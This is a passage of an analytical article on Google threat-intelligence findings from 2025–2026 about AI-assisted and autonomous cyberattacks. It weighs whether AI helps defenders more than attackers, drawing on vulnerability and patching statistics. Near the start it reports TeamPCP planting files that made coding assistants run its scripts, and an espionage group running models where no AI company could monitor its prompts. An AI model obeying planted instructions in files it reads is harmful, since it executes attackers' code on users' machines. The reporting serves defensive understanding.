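A person still chose the goal and supplied the instructions. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence significant, not any new hacking technique. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the theft to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks the software supply chain. The other accounts do not name the attacker, so the attribution is doubtful.

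TeamPCP has a better claim to a novel capability. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the group planted files in software projects that caused programmers' AI assistants to run its scripts. In June Joyce had described attacks on AI software as "traditional supply chain tactics", and tampering with code that other people trust is indeed an old idea. But an assistant that can be made to run harmful code is a new weakness that exists only because the victim uses AI, whether or not the attacker does.

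The September findings also supported a warning from Flynn of Google DeepMind, given on the day of Joyce's 2025 keynote, that attackers would do their serious work on models they ran themselves. GTIG suspected that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, had installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts.

Hultquist now said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". In 2023 he had criticised other people's estimates as not grounded in observation. His own statement was also an assumption, but three years of cases made it a fairly safe one. Influence campaigns had changed less. GTIG found that AI helped them with translation, writing and fake personas but had produced no major advance. GTIG had not seen anyone successfully run interactive AI bots in a live campaign.

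### November 2026: the "significant threshold"

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced in the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Two weeks earlier, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), GTIG and Mandiant had advised companies on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who used agentic security-testing tools.

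The new case was exploit_agent, a system that the researchers found on an exposed server. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that several AI agents continuously compared widely used software before and after its makers released patches. The system inferred from the changes what each patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and used it against computers that had not yet installed the patch. Russian-language comments in the code suggested that its builders spoke Russian, but GTIG named no group or government. Stolen data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, so exploit_agent was more than an experiment. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

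Otto reported that GTIG believed this to be the first attack that AI had run from start to finish without human involvement. In the quoted sentence, GTIG made the narrower claim that threat actors had used such tools to automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", which covers getting in but not the later stages of an intrusion. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but their presence alone does not show that the agents ran them unaided.

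*Google* (Mancini, 2026), a story for The Hill, adds that GTIG said the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if a person sets up the system and uses what it steals, while the agents do the work in between. A configuration file on the server contained instructions for the user on where to enter the access keys for AI services, so exploit_agent evidently had a human operator of that kind.

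The change between September and November is also easy to overstate. CyberInsider had reported in September that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous system for discovering and exploiting zero-days in real attacks. The exploit_agent system started from patches, so the vulnerabilities it attacked were no longer zero-days. It automated the attackers' side of the race against slow patchers that Joyce had described in April and June. Finding unknown vulnerabilities and exploiting them against real targets without human help would be a bigger step.

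The tools were still crude. They left traces that security teams could recognise, and some of their exploits did not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. AI had probably written them, and most failed. Even so, an attacker who can try thousands of targets with little effort does not need a high success rate.

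Google's publicity went further than the evidence. Its announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), declared, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived," and promoted the company's own AI security product. GTIG asked readers to imagine a hacker who never eats, sleeps or gets tired. Joyce had called much of the discussion "overly alarmist" in 2025, and this language fits that description. She has made no known public comment on the November findings. Hultquist, who spoke for the team, told reporters that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

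GTIG also counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August 2026, according to Otto. The monthly average had been 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The increase is consistent with the start of the flood of vulnerabilities that Joyce had warned Congress about. But the August figure covers only one month, and GTIG had tied only one zero-day exploit to AI by June. Some of the increase could also come from better detection.

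## The claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers, 2025–2026

In 2023 Joyce said that AI held more promise for defenders than for attackers. She gave no figures then, but had some by April 2025. In the article based on her RSA keynote, she argued that the capabilities behind attackers' productivity gains could make defenders "even more resilient". A reader could easily infer that defenders gained more than attackers, because she had just described attackers as gaining rather little, but she did not say so.

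Her first figure was that Google's staff wrote summaries of security and privacy incidents 51% faster with Gemini's help. Human reviewers also rated the quality higher in blind evaluations, so this is fairly good evidence that Gemini helps with the task. But writing summaries is a small part of defence. If a company spends 40 hours on a break-in, including two writing it up, halving the writing time saves one hour, and it doesn't help remove the intruder sooner unless someone was waiting for the summary.

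The second figure concerned fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing requires small test programs that pass those inputs to particular parts of the software. Google used language models to write these programs for 272 open-source projects in C and C++, and code coverage, the amount of code that runs during the tests, rose by up to 7,000%.

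A 7,000% increase multiplies coverage by 71. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the project with that result must have started below 1.5%. Joyce gave no average for the other projects. Running code in a test also doesn't prove it safe. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it would probably have missed the faulty login exception behind the AI-built exploit of May 2026. Attackers can also fuzz the code, since it is public.

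Joyce's other examples included an internal tool that summarised thousands of log entries in minutes, a task that had taken analysts hours. These uses are helpful, but under GTIG's own classification they are productivity gains, which is also what Joyce said attackers were getting. To show a net advantage, she would have needed to compare the two sides, for example by examining whether defenders were now stopping intruders earlier than before, but she offered no such comparison.

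### Big Sleep and the SQLite vulnerability

Joyce had a better case in July 2025. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had built Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the agent used information from Joyce's analysts to find a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program that many phones, browsers and other applications contain. Only attackers had known about the flaw. Joyce wrote that a person would have had to read two versions of the source code and spot the problem by eye, knowing that an attack was coming. Google reported the flaw for patching before the attackers could use it.

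Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. It is the strongest single example in Joyce's favour because the result was protection, not just faster work. Joyce did not name the attackers or describe the intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how close the attack was. She wrote that the attackers had "every intention of using" the flaw, while Google said more cautiously in its announcement that the flaw was at risk of being exploited. Defenders also get no such advance warning about most vulnerabilities.

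Joyce said the success came about because defenders "own and control these systems". That explanation doesn't fit SQLite very well, since anyone can download its source code and run an AI agent on it. Google had an advantage because it learned what the attackers were planning.

Joyce also mentioned a language model that Google had trained on phishing, malware and spam, which blocked 20% more spam in Gmail than before. This figure comes closer to measuring defence than the April figures do, because it counts unwanted messages that were blocked. It has little bearing on attacks that exploit server flaws without using email.

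### June 2026: attackers may lead at first

In her congressional testimony, Joyce said AI would help defenders produce safer code but warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term", because they could use it to find and exploit flaws in large numbers. Defenders have to search the enormous amount of software already in use and fix the flaws they find, while attackers searching the same software need only one flaw that works.

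This was already Google's position. Francis deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, had written in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition created "a critical window of risk". An interviewee on Google's cloud site said more bluntly that attackers benefit more in the short term because they have no bureaucracy or procurement to slow them down, and that good defensive AI tools had yet to appear. The interviewee still expected a net benefit in the long run.

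Joyce proposed a continuous defence in four steps. In "Prepare", AI agents attack an organisation's own network to learn which valuable systems an intruder could reach from outside. "Scan & Prioritize" combines a search for flaws with information about the network and current attacks, so that the security team knows what to fix first. In "Remediate", agents such as Google's CodeMender write, test and apply patches. In "Monitor", other agents watch the live network for suspicious behaviour and respond to it, because scanning code in advance cannot stop a zero-day attack in progress.

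Prioritising flaws is sensible, since a team can't fix thousands at once and many will be out of an attacker's reach. Automatic patching is more speculative. Joyce said it "effectively eliminates the human bottleneck", but she did not say how often CodeMender's patches work or break something else. People are slow partly because they check that a patch won't shut down a hospital's or a power company's systems.

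Automated responses raise a similar problem. Representative Delia Ramirez asked who would be responsible if an AI guarding a city's water supply wrongly judged a system to be compromised, shut off access, and caused a failure. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, replied that he did not know (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

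### August 2026: more good than harm

Two months later Joyce sounded more optimistic. *Google Security Chief* (2026), famesystems' summary of an interview she gave that summer, describes her as convinced that AI does more good than harm in cybersecurity. She cited "plenty of evidence that more zero-days are being found than ever before". She also said that the era of autonomous AI threats had begun. Only 13 months earlier, she had placed attackers in the "before times".

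The evidence she gave is ambiguous, because a newly discovered zero-day helps defenders if they find it first and fix it, but harms them otherwise. According to Sabah's *Google tehdit istihbaratı başkanı* (2026), another summary of her remarks, reports were flooding bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and many companies were struggling to patch their systems. This suggests that flaws were being found faster than companies could fix them.

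Joyce's "more good than harm" claim is consistent with her June warning if she meant the long run, but neither summary gives a time frame. She advised that people who don't work in security and aren't specific targets of serious attackers have no reason to panic. This is reasonable for someone whose phone updates itself, but less comforting to an organisation with old software, because an automated attack can be directed at anyone with unpatched software, however unimportant they are.

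### The gap between finding and fixing

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a patch and they install it. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor and used to advise the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with its Mythos model, and that developers had fixed only 6% of them.

The figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. Anthropic had published its safety report on the Mythos preview only in April, so developers had little time to respond, and the share has presumably risen since. But someone still has to confirm each reported flaw and write a patch that doesn't damage the program, and AI had clearly sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Cable said patching would not solve the problem.

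He wanted developers to rewrite critical software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. He told the subcommittee that AI could cut the cost of such work from millions of dollars to thousands, and the time from years to weeks. This is an argument that defenders have the long-term advantage, since the rewritten code would also resist attackers who use future models to look for those errors.

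Meanwhile, AI is adding new flaws. Cable said that coding agents write more secure code than people do, line for line, but write so much of it that the total number of flaws can still rise. In Corridor's data, 13% of agents' code changes contained vulnerabilities. Corridor sells a way to prevent such flaws, so its numbers call for some caution too.

The restricted release of Mythos gave some defenders a head start. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said that Anthropic had shared the model with roughly 50 large companies before any public release. Representative Seth Magaziner had heard from some of the world's largest financial institutions that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. Such a head start is temporary, however. Cable estimated that freely downloadable models were only a couple of months behind, and Joyce told the same hearing that attackers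 were already writing exploits without the newest models.

Google has responded by putting more pressure on software makers. Its Project Zero team tells a maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details after a deadline. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The aim is to combat what *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) calls an "AI vulnerability avalanche".

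Faster patching leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw on their own. But if a maker misses the deadline, attackers can read about a flaw that its customers cannot yet fix. Even if makers meet the deadline, their customers will receive patches more often and still have to install them.

### What the September 2026 study found

The best available numbers on both sides come from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published on 30 September. GTIG concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that researchers and software makers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and exploitation also rose.

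| Monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Of these, zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Of these, already public (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |

Disclosures doubled within eight months, while exploitation rose by about 70% on the previous year. These figures don't show that defenders are finding flaws faster than attackers can use them, because disclosed flaws still have to be patched and attackers have only ever needed a tiny share of them. Greig (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new vulnerabilities by September, while GTIG had seen attackers exploit 141 in eight months, or roughly two in every thousand. This supports Joyce's advice to prioritise, provided that defenders can tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

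Most of the growth in the last row of the table came from vulnerabilities that were already public. GTIG thought attackers might be using language models to compare patches, software versions and published test code, because this was easier than finding new zero-days. If so, some of the attackers' gains come directly from defenders' work, since every patch contains clues about the flaw it fixes.

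An AI agent from the company Hacktron, working without human help, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let attackers run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. They stole data and installed further malware. Although the defensive AI worked as intended, organisations that patched too slowly were worse off in the short run than if nobody had found the flaw, unless attackers already knew of it.

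The flaws AI finds also seem to be more dangerous. Half of those that GTIG thought AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG attributed much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems rather than searching everything equally. It called the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. *Infosecurity Magazine*, which published Mascellino's article, had separately reported research that found 1% of AI-found flaws had been exploited in real attacks.

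Not all of the increase in disclosures is due to AI. According to CISA, submissions to the main US vulnerability database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a handful of software and equipment makers accounted for many of 2026's disclosures. GTIG said that public data undercounts the flaws AI has found. The number of exploited vulnerabilities does not measure the number of victims, because attackers may use one flaw against ten organisations or ten thousand.

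### Who can use the defenders' advantage

The best theoretical argument for Joyce's side is that defenders know more about their own systems. deSouza bases his case on this in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*. A company can give an AI system its own source code, network plans, access rights and activity logs. An intruder has to piece much of this together from outside and risks detection while doing so. The same model should therefore be more useful to the defender. Cable had some evidence for this from software development, where vulnerabilities fell by 60% when Corridor's customers gave coding agents the right context at the planning stage.

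The advantage is real for Google, which writes much of its own software and employs people to repair it. A small hospital mostly buys software it cannot inspect or fix, and may not have a full list of its computers. Ogles said that many smaller organisations struggle with these basics. Representative Vince Fong raised the same concern about rural hospitals and small utilities, which might receive the same list of flaws as a technology company but have no realistic way to keep up.

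AI may also make such places more attractive targets. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, told the subcommittee that small operators in water, healthcare and local government might not have been worth an attacker's time in the past. Automation reduces the effort needed to attack each of them. AI could therefore help defenders more than attackers on average and still leave the weakest defenders worse off.

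Joyce answered Ogles by proposing cybersecurity grants that would provide expertise and money. She said no one defending critical infrastructure should have to go "toe to toe with nation states and cyber criminals" alone. Cable thought many of these organisations' problems were simple enough to fix without the most advanced AI, and that software makers should do more of the work. Both proposals imply that better AI tools won't reach everyone without help.

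Even prompt patching can come too late. In September, the software company Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler products that attackers were already exploiting. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update. A patch does not remove an intruder who has already got in. A short-staffed hospital would find it harder to search for signs of a break-in than to install the update.

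### Google's interest and the independent evidence

Google sells the kind of defence that Joyce recommends. In her testimony, she named CodeMender and cited the launch of Google AI Threat Defense, which the company also promoted alongside its November 2026 findings. In a white paper, Google warns of a risk window that "manual patching alone simply cannot close" and then presents its own strategy. OODA Loop's *Google wants AI defense to be as fast as AI offense* describes Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz and the new security agents that Google Cloud announced at its 2026 Next conference.

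None of this makes Joyce wrong, and her warning that attackers might lead at first was not simply a sales pitch. But warning about faster attacks also helps to sell faster defences. Google also chose which successes to publish, and it measured the 51% and 7,000% figures itself, on its own tools. GTIG's September study covers only the activity GTIG could see.

There is good evidence from outside Google that AI can find software flaws, and some evidence that it can fix them. In written testimony for the June hearing, Meserole cited an AI agent that found and patched a vulnerability in SQLite on its own in a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He also cited researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who used commercial models in 2025 to find 15 zero-days in open-source software. However, attackers can also use AI's ability to find flaws.

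Evidence about the net effect might come from comparing break-ins and losses at similar organisations with and without AI defences, or from tracking how long vulnerable computers stay unpatched as the tools improve. The United States did not even have a reliable count of attacks. Ramirez told the hearing that CISA was still finalising its first mandatory rule for reporting cyber incidents, and that the vast majority of attacks on critical infrastructure went unreported.
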